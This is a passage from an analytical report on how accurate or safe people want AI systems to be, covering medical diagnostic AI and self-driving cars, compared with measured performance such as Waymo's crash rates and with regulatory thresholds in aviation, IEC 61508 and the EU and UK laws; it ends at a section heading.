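Just over half of respondents wanted an AI that supports diagnosis to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, a standard that nearly every dermatologist falls short of by definition. This is surprising, because the user of such an AI is a specialist who can overrule it. Respondents were more lenient about AI for screening, where the user knows less. They may have been comparing the AI with what would happen without it. An AI as accurate as an average dermatologist would help a non-specialist more than it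 would help a dermatologist. Partridge and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

In an earlier Australian survey, 63% of 97 dermatologists wanted diagnostic AI to match or beat the best dermatologists. With samples this small, the fall to 52% in the later survey could easily be due to chance. In the later survey, 41% of respondents also said they lacked the experience to rate the accuracy of current tools, so many had little basis for judging how close the technology was to their standard.

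French cardiologists seem less demanding. Bouali, Domart and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, surveyed 756 professionals, 440 of them cardiologists. Among the cardiologists, 48% would accept an AI as good as the average clinician, 28% wanted expert performance, and 7% wanted better than expert. In the Australian survey, only 23% would have accepted a diagnostic aid that was average or worse. However, the two surveys offered different answer options, asked about different work, and relied on people who chose to respond, so the difference may have little to do with specialty or country.

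### Importance is not a threshold

Outside medicine, Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed 300 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia through an online panel. They asked how important it was that the AI tools people used gave accurate information or outputs, first for work and then for private life. On a five-point scale, 24.1% chose the top answer, "extremely important", for work and 8.8% chose it for private life. Including those who chose "very important", the figures were 67.0% and 32.9%.

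These ratings of importance don't show what error rate people would accept. Someone who calls accuracy extremely important may accept nine right answers in ten, while someone who calls it moderately important may expect 99 in 100. Besanson and Todeschini did not define "accuracy" in the questionnaire, and acknowledge that people may have interpreted it differently. "Work" also covers everything from surgery to drafting an internal memo. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that 88% of US physicians considered validation of safety and efficacy important for adopting AI, but this figure doesn't show how well a tool would have to perform to pass.

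The figures in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* also need some care. The paper reports that only 170 of the 300 respondents answered both questions, so 43% missed at least one. But it reports that about 14% of answers were missing for each question, which could account for at most 28% of respondents. In the abstract, Besanson and Todeschini also give the wrong test statistic for their main result. They report z = 6.29 for the gap between 24.1% and 8.8%, but the body of the paper gives z = 3.80 for that gap and z = 6.29 for the gap between 67.0% and 32.9%.

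The difference holds despite these errors, at least among the 170. Of the people who gave the top rating to only one of the two settings, 29 gave it to work and three to private life, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is consistent with people wanting more accuracy where mistakes have worse consequences or where they must answer for them, but the survey can't separate these two explanations. Dependence on the tools doesn't seem to be the reason, since more respondents said that losing AI apps would significantly affect their private lives (34.1%) than their work (15.3%).

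### From a classifier's score to an acceptable one

Developers know how their classifier scores and want to know whether users will accept its mistakes. In *How Good is 85%?* (2015), Matthew Kay, Shwetak Patel and Julie Kientz proposed a survey tool to measure this, which they call the acceptability of accuracy. People read about an application that makes mistakes at a given rate and say how acceptable they would find it. The researchers can use the answers to predict how acceptable other combinations of errors would be and set a target for the classifier.

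Their target was the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance. It combines sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, with precision, the share of flagged cases that truly have the condition:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Kay, Patel and Kientz asked whether users give precision and recall equal weight, as the F1 score does. A burglar alarm with 85% precision and 85% recall has an F1 score of 0.85. An alarm that catches 98% of burglaries but is wrong a quarter of the times it rings has the same score, as does one that is nearly always right when it rings but misses a quarter of burglaries. A homeowner might accept the second alarm if it sends a text message but object to it if it calls the police.

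If 50 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, the chest-pain AI that the Swedish physicians would accept has a precision of 9% and a recall of 95%. Its F1 score is about 0.17, so a developer who judged it by F1 alone would reject it.

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Rafal Kocielnik, Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett tested two versions of an assistant that spots meeting requests in emails. One version mainly avoided false alarms and the other mainly avoided misses. Both were 50% accurate, but how accurate users thought the assistant was, and how willing they were to accept it, differed greatly between the two versions.

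### How much weight the answers can bear

People asked for a number tend to stay near one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Arvidsson and colleagues told respondents how well the nurse did before asking about the AI, and the Danish staff had just entered a figure for humans. This was reasonable, since few people know how often a nurse misses a heart attack. But it makes it hard to say whether physicians want 95% sensitivity, 11 more patients caught than the nurse, or anything well above the figure they read. Researchers could test this by giving different respondents different figures for the nurse. If physicians still asked for 95% when the nurse caught only 70%, that would be stronger evidence that they want 95% sensitivity however well the nurse does.

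Respondents also seem to have chosen round numbers. Two groups that disagreed about how many misses were acceptable both settled on exactly 50 needless referrals per 100, perhaps more because both liked the idea of "half" than because they agreed on what emergency departments can cope with.

A more serious weakness is that the questionnaire let the Swedish respondents ask for fewer misses without accepting more false alarms, a longer wait or a larger bill. Their answers therefore show what they would like more than the error rate at which they would refuse the system. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies based on interviews, focus groups and observation, and found that views on the minimum accuracy varied, with some participants wanting AI to work "flawlessly".

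A better question would make respondents weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals. For example, they could choose between two chest-pain systems. One catches 95 of 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 50 of 100 other patients. The other catches 98 and needlessly refers 83, much like the cautious ECG algorithm. Among 1,000 patients with 50 emergencies, the second system catches 1.5 more emergencies but makes about 314 more needless referrals. Anyone who prefers it is treating a miss as at least about 210 times as bad as a needless referral. Someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad should choose the first. Respondents could not ask for a system that catches every emergency and needlessly refers only 50 of 100 other patients. Researchers could use their answers directly to calculate a cut-off.

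The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a December 2024 experiment in which 3,000 American adults considered hypothetical medical visits that used AI. The visits differed in several features. Of these, accuracy influenced people's choices the most. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), respondents preferred AI that performed at or above the level of a specialist, and they were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present.

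Ana Bracic, the political scientist who led the experiment, says its advantage is that it captures patients' choices, not just what they call important. This improves on a rating scale, because a respondent who insists on the most accurate AI may have to accept a visit that is worse in other ways. But the visits were imaginary, and the results show which features people favour, not the lowest accuracy they would accept. Including a fee or waiting time in the choices would help more, since it would show how much money or time a patient would give up to raise accuracy from, say, 95% to 98%.

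People may respond less strongly to accuracy figures than their stated requirements suggest. In preparation for an experiment on correcting misinformation, *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* told some participants that an AI fact-checker was 97% accurate and others that it was 67% accurate. A pilot with about 250 people suggested that the effects would be fairly small. A second pilot also called the better system industry-leading and the worse one a beta version, but the new wording made very little difference to how much more reliable people thought the better system was. People may pay closer attention when their own health is at stake, but the gap between 67% and 97% is far larger than the gap between the Swedish triage nurse's accuracy and the accuracy physicians demanded of AI.

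People use AI before it meets their standards. Among the Australian dermatologists, 43% had used AI for clinical purposes, most of them rarely, although no AI tool for diagnosing melanoma had regulatory approval in the country. Arvidsson and colleagues cite surveys in which a quarter of British general practitioners used non-medical-grade generative AI in 2025, up from a fifth the year before. The stated thresholds may still be sincere, since a doctor may use a chatbot to draft a letter but refuse to let it send a patient home. Most of the AI use in the AMA's survey was for documentation and summaries.

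## How safe people want self-driving cars to be, and how safe they are

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison than medical AI does between the safety people ask for and the safety they get. Researchers have asked people in several countries how safe the cars should be, and driverless taxis have covered enough miles in American cities to compare their crash rate with human drivers'. The crash rate is the figure that matters to passengers, though it isn't quite an error rate, since another driver can hit a car that makes no mistakes.

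### Reading a threshold off two curves

The Swedish doctors in the previous section named the error rate they wanted. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, used a less direct method. Interviewers approached people in public places such as parks and shopping malls in South Korea and China and showed them a list of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Respondents rated each risk on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". About half of the 1,048 people in the analysis rated risks from human-driven cars, and the others rated the same risks from self-driving cars. Because each person rated only one kind of car, respondents didn't have to say outright that a machine should be safer.

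The researchers then fitted a curve to each group's answers:

share of people who accept a risk = a − b × log(risk)

The researchers compared the groups by picking a level of acceptance, such as 50%, and finding the risk at which each curve reached it. If half of people accept a risk of 10 in a million from human drivers but only 2 in a million from self-driving cars, this implies that people want self-driving cars to be five times as safe. The researchers repeated this for levels from 30% to 80% and averaged the ratios.

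For deaths, the average ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, it was 3.5 in both countries.

Because the risk scale is logarithmic, a modest difference in opinion produces a large ratio between the risks people accept from human-driven and self-driving cars. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in risk, and is 13 points lower at any given risk when the car drives itself. Self-driving cars would then have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe to be equally accepted. A gap of 10 points would make the ratio 3.2, and a gap of 16 points would make it 6.3. The conclusion that people want self-driving cars to be several times as safe is therefore more reliable than the exact multiple.

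Liu and colleagues checked the result with Korean students. When a self-driving taxi was as safe as the average human driver, students' willingness to ride in it averaged 4.6 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for a taxi with a human driver. A later group of 120 students read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, and their average was 5.6, which did not differ significantly from the rating for the human driver. This fits the survey, but the researchers tested no multiple other than five, so a taxi three times as safe might have been rated nearly as high. The students still reported more fear of the self-driving taxi, even when it was five times as safe.

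Students found the risk of an equally safe self-driving car less acceptable. Lower trust in its driving statistically explained this difference, but fear did not. Some students may have doubted that the car would be as safe as the question stated. If so, they wanted part of the extra safety to allow for this doubt, and better evidence could reduce that part.

### Risks that people reject but take anyway

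The same respondents also rejected the risk that human drivers already impose. The table shows how many deaths a year would result, in a population of 10 million, from the risks that half of respondents would accept.

| | Acceptable from human drivers | Acceptable from self-driving cars | Actual road deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 100 | 22 | 850 |
| China | 21 | 5 | 1,880 |

Judging by respondents' answers, roads were about eight times too dangerous in South Korea and about 90 times too dangerous in China, yet people in both countries continue to travel on them. Self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe as existing traffic to satisfy half of respondents in South Korea, and 376 times as safe in China.

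Researchers have long disagreed about what evidence shows how much risk people will accept. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring it from behaviour. His method assumes that society has already struck a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so a new technology is acceptable if it is no riskier than an old one with similar benefits. By that standard, a self-driving car need only be as safe as a human driver. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly. According to Liu and colleagues, that study and a later repetition found that people wanted the risk of motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower, which is close to the Korean result.

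Neither people's behavior nor their questionnaire answers are enough alone to show what risks they accept. Someone who drives to work may have no other way to get there, so driving doesn't show that they find the risk acceptable. They also may not know how large the risk is. In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), 75% of American adults called driving very or somewhat safe compared with other ways of getting around. Questionnaires have a different problem, because respondents can reject a risk without having to give up their car.

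The ratio between the risks people accept from the two kinds of car is probably more informative than either figure alone. If people understate the risk they would tolerate by the same factor for both, the error cancels out. The Chinese respondents accepted about a fifth of the risk that the Koreans did, yet both groups wanted self-driving cars to be safer by a similar multiple.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

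People may want a self-driving car to be much safer than the average driver because they think they are much safer drivers themselves. Psychologists call the tendency to rate oneself above average the better-than-average effect. In three studies with 4,566 Americans, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021) tried to separate this effect from a dislike of being driven by a machine.

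In the first study, 1,745 people gave the minimum level of safety they would require to accept a ride from Uber or Lyft. Half considered a self-driving car, and half considered a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The median respondent estimated that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving more highly wanted the self-driving car to be safer.

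The 66% figure doesn't prove that people overrate themselves, because a few bad drivers can cause a large share of accidents. Suppose nine drivers in ten have one accident each over some period and the tenth has 11. The average is two, so most drivers are much safer than average, and if everyone drove like them, half of all accidents would disappear.

The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must have been wrong. Respondents again demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, but their exact demands are hard to interpret because the question's examples described cars 10% or 50% safer than the average driver, while the answer scale measured the share of drivers the car should be safer than.

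A minority would accept very little safety. In the second study, 19 people were willing to ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, while one person was willing to ride with a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted the experience.

The third study separated the two explanations most clearly. Its 1,925 participants were randomly assigned to answer about either a human driver or a self-driving car. On average, they wanted the human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and the self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar opinions of their own driving, so inflated self-image can't explain the 11-point gap. The gap is evidence of algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

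Half of the participants first read about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. They rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% among the other participants, and demanded less safety from a human driver. But they demanded about as much safety from a self-driving car as the others did. The results don't rule out a small reduction for self-driving cars, but any reduction was clearly smaller than for human drivers.

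So correcting people's opinion of their own driving probably won't make them much readier to accept a self-driving car, even though people who rate themselves highly demand more from one. Something else may cause both the high self-ratings and the high demands. For example, cautious people may drive carefully and also want a very safe car. The participants may also have lowered their self-ratings out of modesty after reading about the effect, without changing what they believed about their driving.

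### Fifty million miles without a driver

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares human drivers with the driverless taxis of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. It covers four cities from 2021 to 2024 and leaves out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

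The researchers had to count crashes the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So the researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They kept 64 of 372 driverless Waymo incidents. They were confident about 25 of these and marked the other 39 as "maybe".

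Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. If they had counted only the 25 cases they were confident about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. If they had counted all 372 incidents, it would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but that would compare even Waymo's minor scrapes with only the human crashes that people report. Including every "maybe" was a cautious choice. Across all the companies, police were reportedly involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers called reportable and 16% of the others, which suggests that their judgments were reasonable.

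The results also varied between cities.

| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Humans, crashes per million miles | Difference | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Humans, injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
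| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | none recorded |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it means very little. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was only about half as large as in Phoenix, but the reductions in injury crashes were similar across the three larger markets. Part of the difference may therefore come from which minor crashes drivers report. Arizona, for example, requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California. The similar reductions in injury crashes could also be luck, since there were only 14 such crashes in total.

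The 81% reduction in injury crashes probably overstates how much safer a passenger is, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car, 15 (45%) involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with about 42% for human drivers. Based on these small numbers, a crash in an occupied Waymo car was about as likely to hurt someone as a crash with a human driver. Passengers are safer because the cars crash less often, which puts the improvement closer to threefold than fivefold. Empty cars still reduce the number of people hurt, as long as they don't add traffic.

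Waymo's cars also drove in somewhat different conditions. Nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slower roads should make injuries less likely. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures for each type of road or time of day, so they couldn't adjust for either.

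The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is the right one for estimating the effect of replacing a typical mix of drivers with Waymo's cars. But a sober, attentive driver who switches to a Waymo car would reduce their risk by less than 68%, and might not reduce it at all. It is therefore reasonable for people who consider themselves better than average to ask whether the car is safer than they are, even if many of them overestimate how well they drive.

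The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. If Waymo had avoided all ten, its crash rate would have been 73% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. To improve much beyond that, its cars would have to avoid more of the crashes that other people cause. Whether a self-driving car can meet a demand that it never crash therefore depends partly on what other road users do.

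All these rates use mileage reported by Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for their cars. Waymo reports that its driverless travel in San Francisco grew from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues note that its reported total rose even more sharply in 2025. They also cite a 2024 study by Waymo researchers that put the company's crash rate 55% below that of human drivers. The independent estimate is more favourable to Waymo than this one, so the company's involvement is less likely to explain the result.

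### Do the cars meet the demand?

A 68% reduction in crashes makes Waymo's cars about three times as safe, and an 81% reduction in injury crashes makes them about five times as safe. The "four to five times" demanded in the Asian survey concerned deaths, so the injury-crash figure does not show that Waymo has met that demand. The next table compares figures for the same type of outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

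| Kind of crash | Times as safe, as Koreans require | Times as safe, as Chinese require | Times as safe, as measured for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 (3.1 to 9.1) |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 | too few miles to tell |

Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the period. But human drivers would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. So Waymo's record is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, and even weaker evidence that they are five times safer.

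Waymo's injury record is good enough for the Chinese respondents and probably for the Koreans, if empty cars count in its favour. Its record on minor crashes falls a little short, but the difference is within the margin of error. The comparison is limited because it sets the wishes of people in Asia against a record from American cities. The respondents also rated risks per person per year, while the IIHS measured crashes per mile. If cheap driverless taxis led people to travel twice as far, a car five times as safe per mile would reduce each person's yearly risk by a factor of only 2.5.

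In Shariff's first study, the median American respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Waymo's crash rate is 68% below average. If those respondents wanted a car that drove as safely as they thought they did, Waymo's cars roughly meet that standard, at least on city streets.

### Whether data or rides change people's minds

Most people are still uncomfortable with self-driving cars. According to *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 71% of American adults would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from late 2026, found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

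People can be fairly comfortable with a technology and still hold it to a strict standard, perhaps because they expect it to meet that standard. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57% of adults across 29 countries would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, but that people in South Korea and Japan were more at ease. South Koreans were also the respondents who wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers.

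Better safety figures may do little to ease some of people's discomfort with self-driving cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same cost and convenience, and 85% chose the human driver while 6% chose the driverless taxi. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, Londoners mostly feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans, trust remained limited even when respondents were asked to suppose the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

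Safety figures can raise trust when people believe them. The Korean students who read that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as a human driver rated their trust in its driving at 6.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 among those who read that it was equally safe. The two groups took part in separate surveys, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Outside a questionnaire, people first have to hear about the figure and believe it. Knowing more about self-driving cars in general doesn't seem to be enough to raise trust. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* describes a survey by the market researcher J.D. Power in which the share of Americans who could define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while confidence did not change.

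A good local safety record may do little by itself to convince people that driverless cars are safe. Waymo's crash rate in Los Angeles was 71% below the human rate, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that most Los Angeles County residents remained sceptical about the safety of driverless taxis. Only 5% of the 1,280 people surveyed had recently used one.

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more positive about them than people who haven't. In Bishop's survey, 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala report a similar gap in *America meets the self-driving car*. Among 8,567 American adults, 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

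It is hard to tell how much of this gap the ride itself caused, because people who already liked the idea were more likely to try it. About a quarter of all adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey were comfortable riding alone, so the 7% who had ridden could all have come from people who were already comfortable. Riders were also younger, richer and more educated than average, and all three traits are associated with greater comfort. A fair test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later survey the whole group, including those who turned the offer down.

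Past riders were about three times as likely as other people to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, but they were just as likely to want a way to take manual control if something went wrong.

People may also start using self-driving cars even if their opinion of them hasn't improved. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it rose. A passenger may take a driverless taxi because it arrives first, regardless of what they think of the company.

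### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

If people wait for very safe self-driving cars, human drivers will keep killing people in the meantime. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many deaths this delay would cause by comparing policies that would allow self-driving cars onto the roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Shariff and colleagues' summary of the study, allowing cars that are 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones.

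Most of those lives would be saved by getting much safer cars sooner. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2018. If cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving, they would have prevented 3,700 deaths that year, while cars that were 90% safer would have prevented 33,300. At those rates, a decade of using the 10% safer cars would save about 37,000 lives, and each year sooner that the 90% safer cars replaced them would save almost 30,000 more. Kalra and Groves's case for early use therefore depends heavily on their assumption that it makes the cars improve faster. If developers could learn as much from simulation or a small fleet, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

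The main objection to introducing self-driving cars early is that their crashes could turn people against the technology. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent 370 deaths a year, but 3,330 people would still die in crashes involving them. Reporters could name those victims but not the 370 people saved, because nobody would know who they were. If public anger then delayed the 90% safer car by a year, about 2,960 more people would die, eight times as many as the 10% safer cars would save in a year.

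Some evidence suggests that people react this strongly. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In American Automobile Association polls that Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Fatal crashes involving Tesla's driving system may also have contributed to this rise. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations that October. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

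Promises of safety may make such reactions worse. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect us. People preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may face more anger after a death than one that advertises a convenient ride.

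However, fear can fade. In its 2025 survey, AAA, as the association is now known, found that six in ten Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, down from 73% in 2018. The backlash argument therefore depends on how long public anger delays the technology, and we can't judge that from two cancelled programmes. Waymo continued to expand after both crashes. The choice is also less stark than the one Kalra and Groves described, because Waymo's cars were already measured to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers on the streets where they operated.

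## Required error rates in regulation, and the testing needed to show they are met

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a fatal crash, but that is too few miles to show how often they would kill someone. Regulators face the same lack of data with any rare harm. They have to decide how much of the harm is acceptable, turn that into a requirement manufacturers can design to, and judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is enough to show the requirement is met.

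### One in a billion flight hours

*System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft. A manufacturer lists the ways the aircraft's systems could fail, which the FAA calls failure conditions. It then classifies each one by the severity of its effects and shows that it is rare enough for its class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
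| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter at each step from minor to major to hazardous to catastrophic failures. Nobody derived these figures by weighing the harms against each other, but if the FAA were allowing the same expected harm in every class, it would be treating a catastrophic failure as 100 times as bad as a hazardous one and a million times as bad as a minor one.

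The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that all of Concorde's system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

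1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

Two of these inputs were rough estimates and the third was a convenient round number. Flying has also become much safer since the 1960s, so the same calculation would now give a stricter limit. The FAA says it has kept the old values because aircraft designed using them and its other safety rules have had an acceptable record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the existing limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

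The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If the model had 100 such conditions, the fleet would have nine catastrophic accidents on average. Aircraft are safer than this only if most of their failure conditions are well below the limit.

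Meeting the required failure rate isn't enough for approval. The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A catastrophe should therefore take at least two failures, which makes very small probabilities easier to reach. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, even though neither part is close to one-in-a-billion reliable. This result depends on the parts being independent, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for fires, leaks, design errors and maintenance mistakes that could disable both.

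### Safety integrity levels

Factories, railways and power plants use a more general scale of four safety integrity levels, or SILs, from the international standard IEC 61508. The standard covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range of failure rates for each level.

| Level | Failures each time the system is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
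| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The first range is for systems needed no more than once a year, and the second is for systems needed more often or continuously. The aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition is at the strictest end of SIL 4.

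Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from a tolerable risk. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes numerical and non-numerical methods for this. In the simplest numerical case, suppose a reactor's pressure would become dangerous once every five years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

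The Swedish physicians wanted a chest-pain AI to catch 95 of 100 emergencies. If a missed emergency counts as a failure when the system is needed, that is one failure in 20, or SIL 1. The nurse in the same survey missed 16 in 100 and would not reach even that lowest level, while members of the public wanted no misses, a stricter requirement than SIL 4. The comparison is loose, because the standard was written for equipment that either works or doesn't, and measuring pressure is easier than recognising a heart attack from a description of symptoms. Besides achieving the failure rate, manufacturers have to satisfy a SIL's requirements for backup parts and for how they design and check the system.

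### Rules that set no number

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, including those used for emergency patient triage, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but doesn't specify that level. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 9 also requires them to test the system against accuracy thresholds that are set in advance and suit its purpose, but the developers propose those thresholds.

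These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

Legislators have good reasons to leave out the number. The right sensitivity for a tuberculosis test differs between Zambia and the United States, and no legislator could choose sensible figures for all of triage, recruitment and exam marking. But a developer that sets its own threshold may choose one that its product already meets. Whether the law prevents this will depend on technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret the word "appropriate".

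Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already judges human driving by this standard. In *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the government describes the standard as higher than that of the average human driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains.

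A car could meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Suppose careful and competent drivers crash half as often as average. A car that crashed 30% less often than average would make the roads safer if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would still crash more often than careful and competent drivers do.

Crash statistics can't easily show whether a car meets the British standard, because they count all drivers, and nobody keeps separate figures for careful and competent ones. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that comparing overall averages could hide important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and road conditions. It recommended combining simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The government's draft relies largely on behaviour that an assessor can examine without waiting for crashes. Its ten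 principles cover, for example, obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

The standard is not yet used to authorise cars. The government published the draft principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expects the final version to go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

### A threshold in stages

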